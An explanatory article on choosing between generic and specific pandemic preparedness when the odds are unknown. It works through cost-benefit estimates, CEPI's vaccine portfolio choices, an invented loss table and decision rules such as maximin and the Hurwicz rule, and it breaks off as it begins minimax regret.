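# Choosing how to prepare for unknown hazards: minimax regret, robust decision making, info-gap analysis and real options

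## The choice between generic and specific preparedness when the odds are unknown

Health ministries, development banks and foundations spend money now on protection against disasters that may come years later or not at all, and they have to decide what kind of protection to buy. *Generic preparedness* is capacity that reduces harm from many hazards, such as broad detection of infections, protective equipment, clean indoor air and factories that can switch from one product to another. A *specific bet* is spending that works well against one named hazard and little or not at all against others. With a fixed budget, spending more on one leaves less for the other.

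Spending on vaccines can be specific or generic. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international funder of vaccine research, and the World Health Organization each keep a list of priority diseases. Lassa fever, Nipah, Rift Valley fever and Middle East respiratory syndrome appear on both lists (Glennerster, Che and colleagues, *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, a 2026 World Bank chapter). Funding a Lassa vaccine is specific preparation, which could be worth a great deal if Lassa fever spreads widely but does nothing if influenza comes instead. Germany made a more generic investment in 2022, when it contracted with five manufacturers to keep production lines for several vaccine technologies ready to activate quickly. Masks are more generic still, since they work to some degree against any airborne disease. In a trial in Bangladesh,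 free surgical masks cut symptomatic infection by over 11 per cent.

The difference between generic and specific preparedness is a matter of degree. For example, a prototype vaccine for a whole family of viruses would help against a new member of that family but probably not against a virus from outside it. How much the spending helps depends on how closely the hazard that arrives resembles the one it was meant for.

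### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In a situation of *risk*, the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and the probability of each. A house has about a 1 in 300 chance of a fire in a given year, and from that figure an insurer can set a premium and a government can decide how many firefighters to hire. The example comes from *The economics of human extinction*, a lecture by the economist and Labor politician Andrew Leigh, which the Australian Treasury published in May 2026. Under *Knightian uncertainty*, the decision-maker has no record from which to estimate such a probability. The term is named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished this kind of uncertainty from risk in 1921.

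*Deep uncertainty* is a wider term for situations in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of outcomes or the model that links actions to outcomes. The model matters as much as the probabilities. Two ministries might agree that a new pathogen has a 1 per cent chance of appearing next year and still disagree about whether a stockpile of masks would slow it down.

### Pricing a pandemic programme

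Cost-benefit analysis treats preparedness as a matter of risk. The analyst multiplies the loss from each possible event by its probability, adds up the results with and without the programme, and compares the difference with the programme's cost. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2022, revised 2023) applies this method to vaccine factories.

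They began with how often pandemics arrive. Large ones are rare, so a short record holds too few of them, but a long record mixes modern conditions with those of centuries that had no antibiotics. Following Marco Marani and colleagues, the three economists used a long record for one purpose and a short one for another. The long record holds 476 significant epidemics since 1600, 271 of them with data on duration and deaths, and it fixes how common small epidemics are relative to large ones. The most recent twenty years of the same data fix how often an epidemic of any size turns up. Seven of those years had a detectable epidemic and thirteen had none. Measure intensity, i, in deaths per thousand people per year. The chance in any one year of an epidemic at least that intense is then

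P(i) = 7/20 × 0.38 × [1 + 1.41 × (i − 0.001) / 0.0113]^(−1/1.41)

The 7/20 is the recent arrival rate, and the rest of the formula comes from the long record. The 0.38 is the fitted chance that an epidemic passes the threshold of detection, and the bracket describes how fast the odds fall as intensity rises. Covid-19 had an intensity of about 0.32, which gives 0.0096, or just under 1 per cent a year. This agrees with the paper's description of Covid-19 as a one-in-105-year event.

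Next they estimated the cost of a pandemic at each level of intensity. They valued a death at $1.3 million, a global average. They estimated lost output from a line fitted to five epidemics (the 1918 influenza, SARS, Ebola, Zika and Covid-19), and assumed that the ratio of schooling losses to output losses would be the same as for Covid-19. On these assumptions, the world's expected losses from pandemics are $712 billion a year, 73 per cent of them from deaths. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, the present value of all future losses is $17.8 trillion.

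The programme costs $60 billion up front and $5 billion a year to maintain. It pays for enough spare vaccine capacity that, with whatever factories can add once a pandemic starts, the world could vaccinate 70 per cent of its people within six months. It is compared with a fairly capable status quo, in which governments also run a vaccination campaign and build factories before regulators approve a vaccine, but start only when the pandemic does. Spending in advance finishes the campaign about seven months sooner. That averts a further $539 billion in expected losses in the next pandemic, at an additional expected cost of $35 billion, for a net gain of $504 billion.

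The model allows for the possibility that the factories will not suit whatever arrives. A third of the capacity goes to mRNA vaccines and the rest to other types. The authors assume a 50 per cent chance that both groups of technology yield a working vaccine, a 15 per cent chance for each that it alone does, and a 20 per cent chance that neither does. They also halve the harm that vaccines are assumed to relieve, because better treatments, public reluctance or a superior technology could reduce the benefit. The expected-value approach thus deals with an unknown hazard by attaching a probability to each way in which the preparation might fail to fit.

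Glennerster, Snyder and Tan then changed their assumptions one at a time. A selection of the results, in billions of dollars:

| Assumption changed | Expected loss per year | Net gain from the programme |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 712 | 504 |
| Pandemics half as likely | 356 | 293 |
| Pandemics twice as likely | 1,165 | 749 |
| No cap on the largest pandemics | 1,486 | 1,255 |
| Discount rate of 2% | 2,136 | 1,045 |
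| Discount rate of 6% | 582 | 328 |

The annual loss runs from $356 billion to $2.1 trillion. The top of that range comes from a choice about how much weight to give the future, which no data on pathogens could settle. The gain is large across the whole range. In the same analysis, pandemics would have to be twenty times rarer than the baseline before the programme stopped being worthwhile. This is a strong case for building vaccine capacity instead of waiting.

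The 2026 World Bank chapter by Glennerster and colleagues repeats the $712 billion figure and the cost of the programme. It reports a gross benefit of $539 billion, which is the same result as the $504 billion after costs. It also estimates that the programme would cost about $4,000 per year of life saved, counting deaths alone. The larger change is in the arrival rate. The chapter cites Nita Madhav and colleagues, who expect about three pandemics a century at least as severe as Covid-19, where the earlier paper has one. The gap in deaths is wider. Removing the allowance for income growth from the baseline mortality loss and dividing by $1.3 million gives roughly 240,000 deaths a year, while Madhav and colleagues expect respiratory diseases alone to kill an average of 2.5 million. The estimates differ by a factor of ten even though both groups study familiar kinds of pandemic with centuries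 of records.

### Where the calculation depends on the past

The estimate rests on two assumptions, both of which the authors acknowledge. First, they "simply assume" that the current arrival rate will persist. They note that the rate has changed before, since antibiotics made bacterial epidemics rarer and climate change may be making it easier for animal viruses to reach people, and that the last twenty years were quiet by historical standards. But the 7/20 in the formula is based only on past epidemics, so if a new technology creates a new way for epidemics to start, the figure will not reflect it until those epidemics have occurred.

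The other assumption is a cap on the largest pandemics. The formula has such a heavy tail that extreme pandemics dominate the average. Its shape parameter is 1.41, and distributions of this family have no finite mean when that parameter is above 1, so the expected loss is finite only because the tail is cut off. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan cut it at 17.8 deaths per thousand per year, based on the highest credible toll for the 1918 influenza, 100 million people over three years. The formula gives a pandemic of that size or worse about one chance in 1,800 each year, and the baseline treats every one of them as no worse than 1918. They call this cap conservative, and for natural pandemics it probably is. The table shows that expected losses double without it, with human extinction as the only remaining limit. There are no observations between 1918 and extinction, so the choice of where to cut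 is a judgement.

Neither assumption much affects the paper's own conclusion, because the case for the programme holds even if the arrival rate is wrong by a factor of twenty. They matter more when the same method is used to divide money between generic preparedness and a specific bet. Suppose a given sum buys either a generic programme that averts a fraction g of the harm from any hazard, or a specific bet that averts a larger fraction s of the harm from one named hazard and nothing from the others. If all hazards are equally severe, the specific bet has the higher expected benefit when the named hazard accounts for more than g/s of all future hazards. For example, if s is three times g, the named hazard must make up more than a third of arrivals.

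The overall arrival rate has dropped out of that condition, so doubling or halving it changes how much to spend in total but not how the two options rank. The ranking depends on the *share* of future hazards that the named one will supply, which the sensitivity tests in the table do not vary. Influenza outbreaks have recurred in a fairly constant pattern for some 300 years, so a funder who wants to bet on a universal influenza vaccine can argue from something like known odds. A hazard produced by new technology has no such record, and the total used to calculate its share has to include *unlisted hazards*, dangers that nobody named when the options were compared.

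No one seems to have properly compared generic and specific preparedness, even for natural diseases. The published estimates cover factories, but most specific bets are in vaccine research. The World Bank chapter reports that a similar analysis of vaccine research is still under way, and calls it "reasonable to suppose" that the large benefits will apply to research too.

### AI-assisted science and new hazards

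Artificial intelligence applied to biology currently adds more uncertainty to the odds than any other technology. Governments and developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI treat its misuse as one of the emerging risks most in need of study. Language models now outscore experts on many written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. The best evidence so far is mixed on whether this makes a new hazard more likely.

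Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked through demanding laboratory tasks without human guidance. All had the internet, and half also had the leading language models of the time, with certain safety filters switched off. The main measure, which the researchers fixed in advance, was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), so AI made no detectable difference on this measure.

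The result was not quite null, because people with AI got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 per cent interval, 0.74 to 2.62, runs from a moderate hindrance to a substantial help. Too few people in either group completed the tasks for the trial to distinguish a small effect from none.

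In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by contrast, access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The difference between the two studies fits what Hong and colleagues saw in the laboratory, where the models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for some tasks and wrong materials for others, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

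Neither result is enough to estimate an annual probability. The chance that somebody causes a new kind of outbreak depends on how many people try, how often they would succeed without AI, how much AI raises that rate, and how well detection and response work afterwards. Hong and colleagues measured only how much AI raises the success rate, and only for novices. Trained scientists and state programmes may gain more from AI, or less. The models in the trial date from mid-2025, and developers have since replaced them with stronger ones, so even this figure is probably out of date. No experiment can measure how many people try.

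The historical record does not settle the odds. Leigh cites a count of 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people. Treated as an arrival rate, that count makes the hazard almost negligible, but Leigh takes it as evidence that attackers kept trying with whatever tools they had and that a lack of capability held them back. If he is right, that constraint may be weakening, and the record will look reassuring until the constraint gives way. AI also helps the people who design vaccines and diagnostics. People therefore disagree about the direction of its net effect as well as the size, which is why "deep uncertainty" describes this case better than a wide error bar would.

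### The case for breadth and the case for rough numbers

Leigh argues that broad resilience is worth more of the budget than narrowly tailored preparedness, because an engineered pathogen may not resemble anything that occurs in nature. He describes the danger as a race between the stock of harmful capability and the stock of defensive capacity. The defenses he lists are nearly all generic: broad diagnostics, real-time surveillance, rapid sequencing, flexible vaccine platforms and public-health institutions that people trust.

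Leigh's argument is plausible, but he states it in a sentence and puts no numbers to it. In the terms used above, he is claiming that any one named hazard will cause only a small share of future harm, which is itself a claim about probabilities, however loosely he holds it. He also doesn't address g, the fraction of harm that generic capacity averts. A broad programme that averts 5 per cent of the harm from every hazard can do less good than a narrow one that averts 90 per cent of the harm from a fairly common hazard. Someone who expects influenza to cause most of the serious pandemics of the coming decades could accept everything Leigh says about engineered pathogens and still spend a good part of the money on an influenza vaccine.

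Leigh accepts that Knightian uncertainty makes the expected-value framework harder to apply, but argues that dropping cost-benefit analysis would lose "a disciplined way to reckon with the scale of the loss". When the possible loss is enormous, even a small and uncertain probability can justify substantial spending. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Leigh cites, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at around 3 per cent over the next century. Although that figure is one person's judgement, it is still a reason for a finance ministry to think that zero is probably the wrong number to use.

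Rough probabilities are also worth keeping because a budget implies them anyway. A government that puts everything into one named vaccine is acting as though the named hazard's share were above g/s, even if nobody has written the ratio down. Writing it down at least lets others object. An analyst can then calculate the probability at which the decision would change, as Glennerster, Snyder and Tan did. If that probability is twenty times lower than the estimate, the analyst doesn't need a better estimate.

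How far rough probabilities can settle the choice between generic and specific preparedness depends on the threshold at which specific preparedness becomes the better option. If preparing for a named hazard is better only when that hazard makes up more than 80 per cent of what is coming, few people would choose it, and rough estimates are enough to decide. If the threshold is 30 per cent, and informed people put the share anywhere from 5 to 60 per cent, the choice depends on whose estimate is used. Averaging the experts' estimates would produce a ranking, but a slightly different panel could reverse it.

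Four methods for making such choices each replace the question "what is most likely?" with a different one. Minimax regret measures how far each option falls short of the best option in each future considered, and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. Robust Decision Making, a procedure from the American research institute RAND, tests plans in a large number of computed futures, finds the conditions under which they fail, and uses those conditions to revise the plans. Info-gap analysis starts from a best estimate and measures how wrong it could be before a plan falls below the decision-maker's minimum standard. Real options analysis puts a value on spending that makes it possible to act later, once more is known, such as building a vaccine factory that can switch products. Like cost-benefit analysis, it usually needs probabilities, but it uses them at a different point. A single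 worked example with invented numbers, in which a funder divides a fixed budget, allows a comparison of all four.

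## Listing the options and futures and filling in the losses

All four methods start with the same steps and differ only afterwards. An analyst lists the options and the futures, estimates the loss from every option in every future, and removes any option that a single other option beats in all of them. A *future* is one possible state of the world, such as an outbreak of Lassa fever or a decade in which nothing happens. Robust Decision Making generates its futures by computer, but somebody still has to decide what can vary and how well each programme works.

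### Options

The list of options should include doing nothing, because a programme can cost more than it saves, and the table won't show this without that row for comparison.

Mixtures also belong on the list of options, because funders rarely put all their money into one. In November 2019 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) was funding three *platforms* and 19 candidate vaccines against named diseases, according to *Developing vaccines against epidemic-prone emerging infectious diseases*. A platform is a standard process for making vaccines that developers can adapt to a new pathogen. Covid-19 appeared within weeks. None of the 19 candidates targeted the virus that caused it, though several targeted Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which is caused by a related coronavirus.

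The list also needs options between the two extremes. *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (2026) sets out CEPI's next strategy, which is to pay for research on the most critical virus families, for platforms, and for networks of laboratories, trial sites and manufacturers. An analyst who offers a funder only "one vaccine" or "general capacity" leaves out the choice CEPI is making.

### Futures described by their properties

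An unlisted hazard has no name to put at the head of a table column, but the analyst can describe it by the properties that affect how well each option works. Three useful properties are how fast it spreads, how much warning it gives, and how closely it resembles the hazard that a specific option was designed for. For example, the analyst can score a mask stockpile or a Lassa vaccine against a hazard that spreads fast, gives two weeks' warning and does not resemble Lassa.

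A modelling study that CEPI summarised in *New study shows all-in-one coronavirus vaccines could save millions of lives* took this approach to the sarbecoviruses, the group that includes the viruses behind SARS and Covid-19. The modellers varied how fast the next virus would spread and how long developers would need to make a vaccine tailored to it. If the virus spread slowly, giving a broadly protective vaccine to the contacts of infected people could help to end the outbreak. If it spread as fast as Covid-19, the broad vaccine could not contain it but could protect the people most at risk until the tailored one was ready. If that took 250 days, the broad vaccine could cut deaths in an average upper-middle-income country by more than half. The modellers did not have to specify the virus, but they assumed it would be a sarbecovirus, so the results apply only to outbreaks that the broad vaccine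 could protect against.

The worked example therefore uses a *match*, m, to measure how closely the hazard that arrives resembles the one the specific bet was built for, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (exactly). A MERS vaccine has a match of 1 with MERS, between 0 and 1 with another coronavirus, and about 0 with influenza. The match depends on both the hazard and the bet, so a funder comparing two vaccines needs two match scores for every future.

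With futures described this way, two experts who disagree about which pathogen will come next can still agree that m might be anywhere from 0 to 1, and then ask which option they would want at each value. But the analyst has to pick the right properties. If every future in the table involves something that spreads through the air, the table leaves out hazards that spread through food or water, however many values of m the analyst tries.

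### The worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. A funder has $10 billion to spend on preparedness. Either no hazard comes, or one comes that would do $1,000 billion of damage if nobody had prepared. All losses below are in billions of dollars and include what the funder spends.

The specific bet costs 10 and prevents 90 per cent of the damage times the match. Its loss if a hazard comes is

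10 + 1,000 × (1 − 0.9m) = 1,010 − 900m

The generic programme also costs 10, but it returns 4 in peacetime benefits, such as fewer ordinary infections in buildings with clean air, so its net cost is 6. It prevents 40 per cent of the damage from any hazard, plus another 10 per cent times the match, on the idea that broad measures work a little better against a hazard that people already understand. Its loss is

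6 + 1,000 × (1 − 0.4 − 0.1m) = 606 − 100m

| Option | Loss if a hazard comes, for any match m | No hazard | Named hazard (m = 1) | Unlisted hazard (m = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Specific bet | 1,010 − 900m | 10 | 110 | 1,010 |
| Generic programme | 606 − 100m | 6 | 506 | 606 |
| Half on each | 808 − 500m | 8 | 308 | 808 |

The specific bet loses less than the generic programme only when m is above 0.505, the point at which 1,010 − 900m equals 606 − 100m. It loses less than doing nothing once m passes about 0.011. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example holds speed and warning time fixed. In a fuller version, the generic programme's 40 per cent might fall to 20 per cent for a hazard that gave factories too little warning to switch products.

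All four options stay in the table because none does worse than another in every future. Doing nothing is best when no hazard comes, the specific bet is best against the named hazard, and the generic programme is best against the unlisted one. The half-and-half mixture is never best, but no other option beats it in every future.

The list has to include mixtures before any option is removed. Suppose another programme has losses of 9, 400 and 900 in the three futures. No other pure option beats it in all three, because it loses less than the generic programme against the named hazard, less than the specific bet in the other two futures, and less than doing nothing whenever a hazard comes. The half-and-half mixture does beat it in all three, with losses of 8, 308 and 808, so a funder who compared only pure options would keep a programme there is no reason to choose.

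The mixture's row depends on an assumption, which is that effects are proportional to spending. If the funder puts a share x of the budget into the specific bet and the rest into the generic programme, the loss is 6 + 4x when no hazard comes and

606 + 404x − (100 + 800x)m

when one does. Each billion moved from the generic programme to the bet then raises the loss from an unlisted hazard by 40.4 and lowers the loss from the named hazard by 39.6, whether it is the first billion moved or the last.

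The results of real programmes are seldom proportional to spending. Half the money for a vaccine may buy half a clinical trial and no vaccine, so the mixture would be worse than the table shows. Other spending has falling returns. If each of several independent research projects has a 20 per cent chance of success, one project gives a 20 per cent chance of at least one success, two give 36 per cent and three give about 49 per cent, so the first project adds more than the third. When both options have falling returns, a mixture does better than the proportional formula gives. The proportional assumption is a reasonable starting point when nobody knows which effect is stronger, but an analyst who recommends a mixture should check whether the recommendation still holds without it.

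### Estimating how well a programme would work

The 90 and the 40 per cent in the worked example are assumed figures. In *Prioritizing investments in rapid response vaccine technologies for emerging infections*, Gouglas and Marsh (2021) give an unusually full account of how a real funder, CEPI, tried to estimate such figures. Gouglas worked for CEPI and Marsh received fees from it, so theirs is an insider's account, but they are frank about the difficulties.

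In 2017 CEPI had about $140 million to spend and asked for proposals for platforms that could respond quickly to unknown pathogens. Sixteen projects reached an extended review in the spring of 2018. Together they would have cost $390 million, with individual budgets from $6 million to $65 million. They covered five types of technology: RNA, viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genetic instructions), DNA, proteins, and genes that instruct the body to make antibodies. None had yet reached human trials.

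Gouglas and Marsh calculated each project's chance of success by multiplying its chances on seven factors. The developer had to be competent, the plan had to be feasible, and the platform had to produce protection against new diseases. The platform's vaccines had to be safe, and practical to store and deliver in an outbreak. The platform also had to allow fast production in large volumes and stay in use until an emergency came. Multiplying treats the factors as independent and makes the result very sensitive to small differences of opinion. If a reviewer gives every factor 80 per cent, the product is about 21 per cent, while 70 per cent for every factor gives about 8 per cent.

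Twenty-seven reviewers supplied the figures, with four or five assessing each project. For each factor, a reviewer gave a worst case, a best case and a most likely value. A computer then drew 10,000 samples per project, each time picking a reviewer at random and sampling from that reviewer's range. The final spread therefore reflected both the uncertainty of individual reviewers and the disagreements between them.

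The estimates for different projects overlapped substantially. After the reviewers discussed them face to face, the estimated chances were significantly lower and the projects ranked in a different order. Gouglas and Marsh had already used the first-round estimates to design a survey that asked 48 experts to choose between portfolios. The portfolios differed in, for example, the chance of at least one successful RNA platform, which was 0, 30 or 60 per cent. After the meeting, the estimated chance of success for a whole type of technology often fell below the middle level in the survey.

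The survey did produce some evidence on mixtures. Raising the chance of a successful RNA platform from 0 to 30 per cent was worth 1.31 on the survey's preference scale, but going from 30 to 60 per cent was worth only 0.36. These numbers measure what experts wanted, not how much harm a second RNA project would prevent. Still, they suggest that experts in the field would not accept the proportional assumption for spending within one type of technology.

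An algorithm then searched for the best set of projects within the $140 million budget. It chose two RNA, two viral vector and two protein projects, the same six that CEPI's scientific advisers recommended. When Gouglas and Marsh compared this portfolio with the second-best one across the simulated samples, it did better in only 54 per cent of them. CEPI's Board approved four of the six projects and dropped the two riskiest after further checks by staff.

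The 54 per cent makes the result look more discouraging than it is. Gouglas and Marsh examined the 88 portfolios that came closest to the best one, and found that four projects appeared in more than 80 per cent of them. The two projects that the Board dropped appeared in 56 and 42 per cent. The analysis could not identify the best complete portfolio, but it gave fairly good grounds for a core of four projects, the same four that the Board funded. An analyst can often learn more from the items that recur across good solutions than from the top-ranked solution alone.

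Even this effort fills in only part of a loss table. The reviewers estimated whether a platform would work, but not how much damage it would prevent. Gouglas and Marsh note that this also depends on how many people an unknown pathogen would put at risk and how badly it would affect them. *Prioritizing investments in new vaccines against epidemic infectious diseases* (Gouglas and Marsh, 2019) describes an earlier CEPI exercise in which reviewers had an easier task, because they at least knew which diseases the vaccines had to stop. In that exercise, 44 experts assessed 18 proposals for vaccines against Lassa, MERS and Nipah.

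CEPI has since developed a tool, described in *The Platform Readiness Dashboard*, that lets it put off part of the judgement. When a health emergency begins, CEPI can shortlist platforms and then assess them more fully against the actual outbreak. This helps it choose which platform to use, but the decision about which platforms to fund still has to be made years earlier, before anyone knows which will suit the outbreak.

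### Writing scenarios for events that have not happened

Properties let analysts describe an unlisted hazard, but give little help in imagining one. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a procedure for imagining the risks of advanced AI, where they think the main obstacle is that analysts cannot list the events to which they would attach probabilities. They divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has imagined. The procedure is meant to move events from the last group to the middle one.

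The model for this approach comes from terrorism insurance. Each year the US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from a detailed fictional attack. One recent exercise described a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. Nothing like it had ever happened, but insurers could work out which of their policies covered buildings in the path of the dust.

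Carpenter and colleagues would turn this into a repeated cycle. An agency writes a scenario with a similar level of detail. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks, estimates how likely the scenario is and how much damage it would do. They also keep updating their estimates for events that do occur. The agency combines all these estimates into a running figure for total risk, publishes it with the scenario, and writes the next one.

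Carpenter and colleagues keep the scenario writers and the underwriters apart because a vivid story can make an event seem more likely than it is. Separate underwriters can read a frightening scenario sceptically and give it a very low probability. They also want each scenario to contain at least one point at which a different action would have prevented the disaster. This may be the most useful part for a preparedness funder, since each such point suggests an option to add to the table.

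They support the proposal with a model in which an analyst who does not speculate underestimates the expected annual loss by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

for each kind of imagined catastrophe. Here λ is how often underwriters expect it per year, ξ is the average loss when it happens, and π is the probability that the analyst would have thought of it anyway. If underwriters expect a $1,000 billion catastrophe once in 200 years, the expected loss is $5 billion a year, and an analyst with a 20 per cent chance of thinking of it unaided misses $4 billion of that.

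This formula measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate, so it does not show that speculation improves accuracy unless the underwriters are roughly right. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge there is "no reality check" on losses from an event that has not happened. They allow for errors in the loss estimates but assume those errors average to zero. If underwriters consistently exaggerate the losses from a certain kind of disaster, more rounds of the procedure would not reveal it. The terrorism exercise is also a weaker precedent for estimating probabilities than for estimating losses, because it mainly asks insurers how much an attack would cost them.

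Carpenter and colleagues list other limits. Writers tend to imagine events like those they have already seen or heard of, and even a very diverse group will fail to imagine some catastrophes. The basic model treats catastrophes as independent, but a power grid failure can also bring down transport and finance. Published scenarios might give ideas to malicious people or, in the case of AI, to systems that choose harmful actions nobody has planned for. A team that has written fifty scenarios may also become too confident that little is left to imagine. The proposal is still a design, and there are no results yet from using it on the risks it was meant for.

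A funder could still use the half that does not need probabilities. Writers produce scenarios, specialists estimate the damage and how much each option would prevent, and the analyst records each scenario's speed, warning time and match. Several scenarios with different plots may have nearly the same properties, and so add only one future to the table. A scenario whose properties are unlike those of any existing column is much more useful.

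### Common errors

The most damaging mistake is to list too few futures. Carpenter and colleagues use Nassim Taleb's term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of assuming that the worst event in memory is the worst that can happen. An analyst who builds the list from past disasters makes the same assumption. In the worked example, suppose the analyst leaves out the unlisted hazard and also forgets the 4 in peacetime benefits. The specific bet then has losses of 10 and 110, and the generic programme has losses of 10 and 510. Because the generic programme is no better in either future, the analyst would discard it before applying any method. Leaving out the named hazard is just as bad, because the specific bet then loses 10 more than doing nothing in both remaining futures and would be discarded instead.

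A list can also divide one kind of future too finely, which can change the winning option even though nothing about the world has changed. Suppose that an analyst, reluctant to guess at probabilities, gives each of the three futures in the table equal weight. The generic programme wins narrowly, with an average loss of about 373 against about 377 for the specific bet. If the analyst then splits the named hazard into two strains, both of which the vaccine stops completely, the specific bet wins easily, with an average loss over four futures of 310 against 406. If the analyst splits the unlisted hazard instead, the generic programme wins easily, with an average loss of 431 against 535.

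The same thing happens with any method that counts the futures in which a plan fails. Listing a future twice doesn't affect rules that use only the largest loss, but omissions affect them as much as they affect any other rule. Carpenter and colleagues make the related point that categories of catastrophe must not overlap if their probabilities are to be added. Describing futures by their properties makes repeated futures easier to spot, because two strains with the same speed, warning time and match are the same future.

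Finally, analysts often assume the effectiveness of generic measures without evidence. A vaccine has usually been tested in a trial, or at least has a target, while "broad capacity" can be assigned a round number that nobody has tested. The Bangladesh mask trial tested one measure against one disease, and nobody can run a comparable trial of a whole package against a disease that does not exist yet. Published figures can also mislead. CEPI cites modelling in which vaccines within 100 days would have saved eight million lives and $13 trillion during Covid-19. CEPI raises money for that goal, and the figure assumes success against a virus that proved to be a good target for vaccines. To use it in a loss table, an analyst would have to add the chance of meeting the goal and an estimate for viruses that are harder to vaccinate against.

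In the worked example, the choice depends heavily on how much of the damage from an unlisted hazard the generic programme is assumed to prevent. If it prevents 20 per cent instead of 40, the specific bet is the better choice at any match above 0.255. If it prevents 60 per cent, the match has to exceed 0.755. An analyst who cannot defend a single figure can report the break-even match for several, so the funder can see how much the recommendation depends on the guess.

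## Choosing by the worst case or by the largest regret

The loss table in the worked example has no probabilities, and no option in it beats another in every future. To choose from it, a funder needs a rule that reduces each row to a single number. By the early 1950s statisticians and economists had four such rules: maximin, the Hurwicz rule, equal weights and minimax regret. In the formulas below, L(a, s) is the loss from option a in future s, in billions of dollars.

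### Maximin

*Maximin* is the rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The funder finds the largest loss in each row and takes the row where that loss is smallest:

choose a to minimise max over s of L(a, s)

The name "maximin" comes from tables of gains, where the rule maximises the minimum. In *Credible Social Planning Under Uncertainty*, the economist Charles Manski (2023) quotes the statistician Abraham Wald, who wrote in 1950 that the rule seemed reasonable in general when no probability distribution over the futures is known.

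In the worked example the worst loss is 1,000 for doing nothing, 1,010 for the specific bet, 808 for the half-and-half mixture and 606 for the generic programme. A maximin funder therefore puts everything into the generic programme. Mixing does not help, because each dollar moved to the specific bet increases the loss from an unlisted hazard, which is the worst case.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends maximin for a narrow class of decisions. He considers it a poor guide for ordinary regulation, because officials who try to eliminate every worst case can easily destroy more than they protect. But he thinks it can be reasonable to give up some gains to avoid a catastrophe when officials cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes and avoiding the catastrophe costs fairly little. The worked example meets these conditions, since the generic programme has a net cost of 6 and lowers the worst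 loss from 1,000 to 606.

That is a good argument for buying some protection. It is less useful for choosing between two kinds that cost about the same, because the maximin choice then depends only on the losses from the unlisted hazard. If the generic programme prevented only 1 per cent of the damage from an unlisted hazard, its worst loss would be 996, and a maximin funder would still prefer it to a vaccine that prevents 90 per cent of the damage from the named hazard.

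A very bad future can also distort the maximin choice. If the table includes a hazard that does 5,000 of damage whatever anyone has bought, the worst losses become 5,000 for doing nothing, 5,006 for the generic programme and 5,010 for the specific bet. The maximin funder therefore does nothing and saves the 6 that the generic programme would cost. Puppe and Schlag (2006) describe this as a central objection to maximin, because the rule depends only on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low they are.

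They also examined a well-known formal argument for maximin. The mathematician John Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, had compared decision rules by the general conditions, or axioms, that each one satisfies. Puppe and Schlag found that Milnor's axioms single out maximin only if the payoffs possible in different futures overlap. If the payoffs in some futures are always worse than in the others, a rule that ignores the bad futures also satisfies the axioms. In the worked example, every loss is between 0 and 10 when no hazard comes and at least 110 when one does, so a funder could satisfy the axioms while ignoring all hazards and buying nothing. The axioms alone are therefore a weak reason to adopt maximin for preparedness.

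Another objection to maximin is that in some cases no amount of evidence would change the decision. The statistician Leonard Savage called the rule "ultra-pessimistic" for this reason in 1951, as Manski notes in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) proves that, for a large class of choices between a new policy and the status quo, it is optimal under maximin to ignore the data and keep the status quo. In the loss table, a maximin funder would not move any money even if trials showed that the specific bet prevented 99 per cent of the damage from the named hazard instead of 90.

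### The Hurwicz rule and equal weights

The economist Leonid Hurwicz, who later shared a Nobel prize for work on mechanism design, proposed a compromise in 1951. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), he set it out in a series of short notes for the Cowles Commission, an economics research group. The funder scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes:

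H(a) = α × min over s of L(a, s) + (1 − α) × max over s of L(a, s)

Lecture slides from TU Delft (2010) call α the coefficient of optimism. At α = 0 the rule is the same as maximin, and at α = 1 the funder looks only at the best case.

The generic programme has a best loss of 6 and a worst of 606, so its score is 606 − 600α. Doing nothing scores 1,000 − 1,000α. The generic programme has the lower score until α reaches 0.985, and above that the funder does nothing. The specific bet never has the lowest score, because its best loss of 10 and its worst of 1,010 are each 10 higher than those of doing nothing. Its loss of 110 against the named hazard is neither its best nor its worst result, so the calculation ignores the 890 it saves there. This is a serious fault for preparedness, because the purpose of a specific bet is to do well in a future that is neither the best nor the worst.

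The *equal-weights* rule uses every entry. With n futures, the funder averages the row:

E(a) = [L(a, s₁) + … + L(a, sₙ)] / n

As the previous section showed, the generic programme has the lowest average, at 373, against 377 for the specific bet and 667 for doing nothing. Under the proportional assumption, a mixture's average lies between those of its two parts (375 for the half-and-half mixture), so no mixture can have a lower average than the better of the pure options. A funder who uses equal weights, or any other fixed set of probabilities, therefore spends the whole budget on one option unless the two tie exactly.

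### Minimax regret

Savage's alternative to maximin starts by subtracting what no decision could have avoided. *Regret* is the loss from an option in a given future minus the loss from the best available option in that future:

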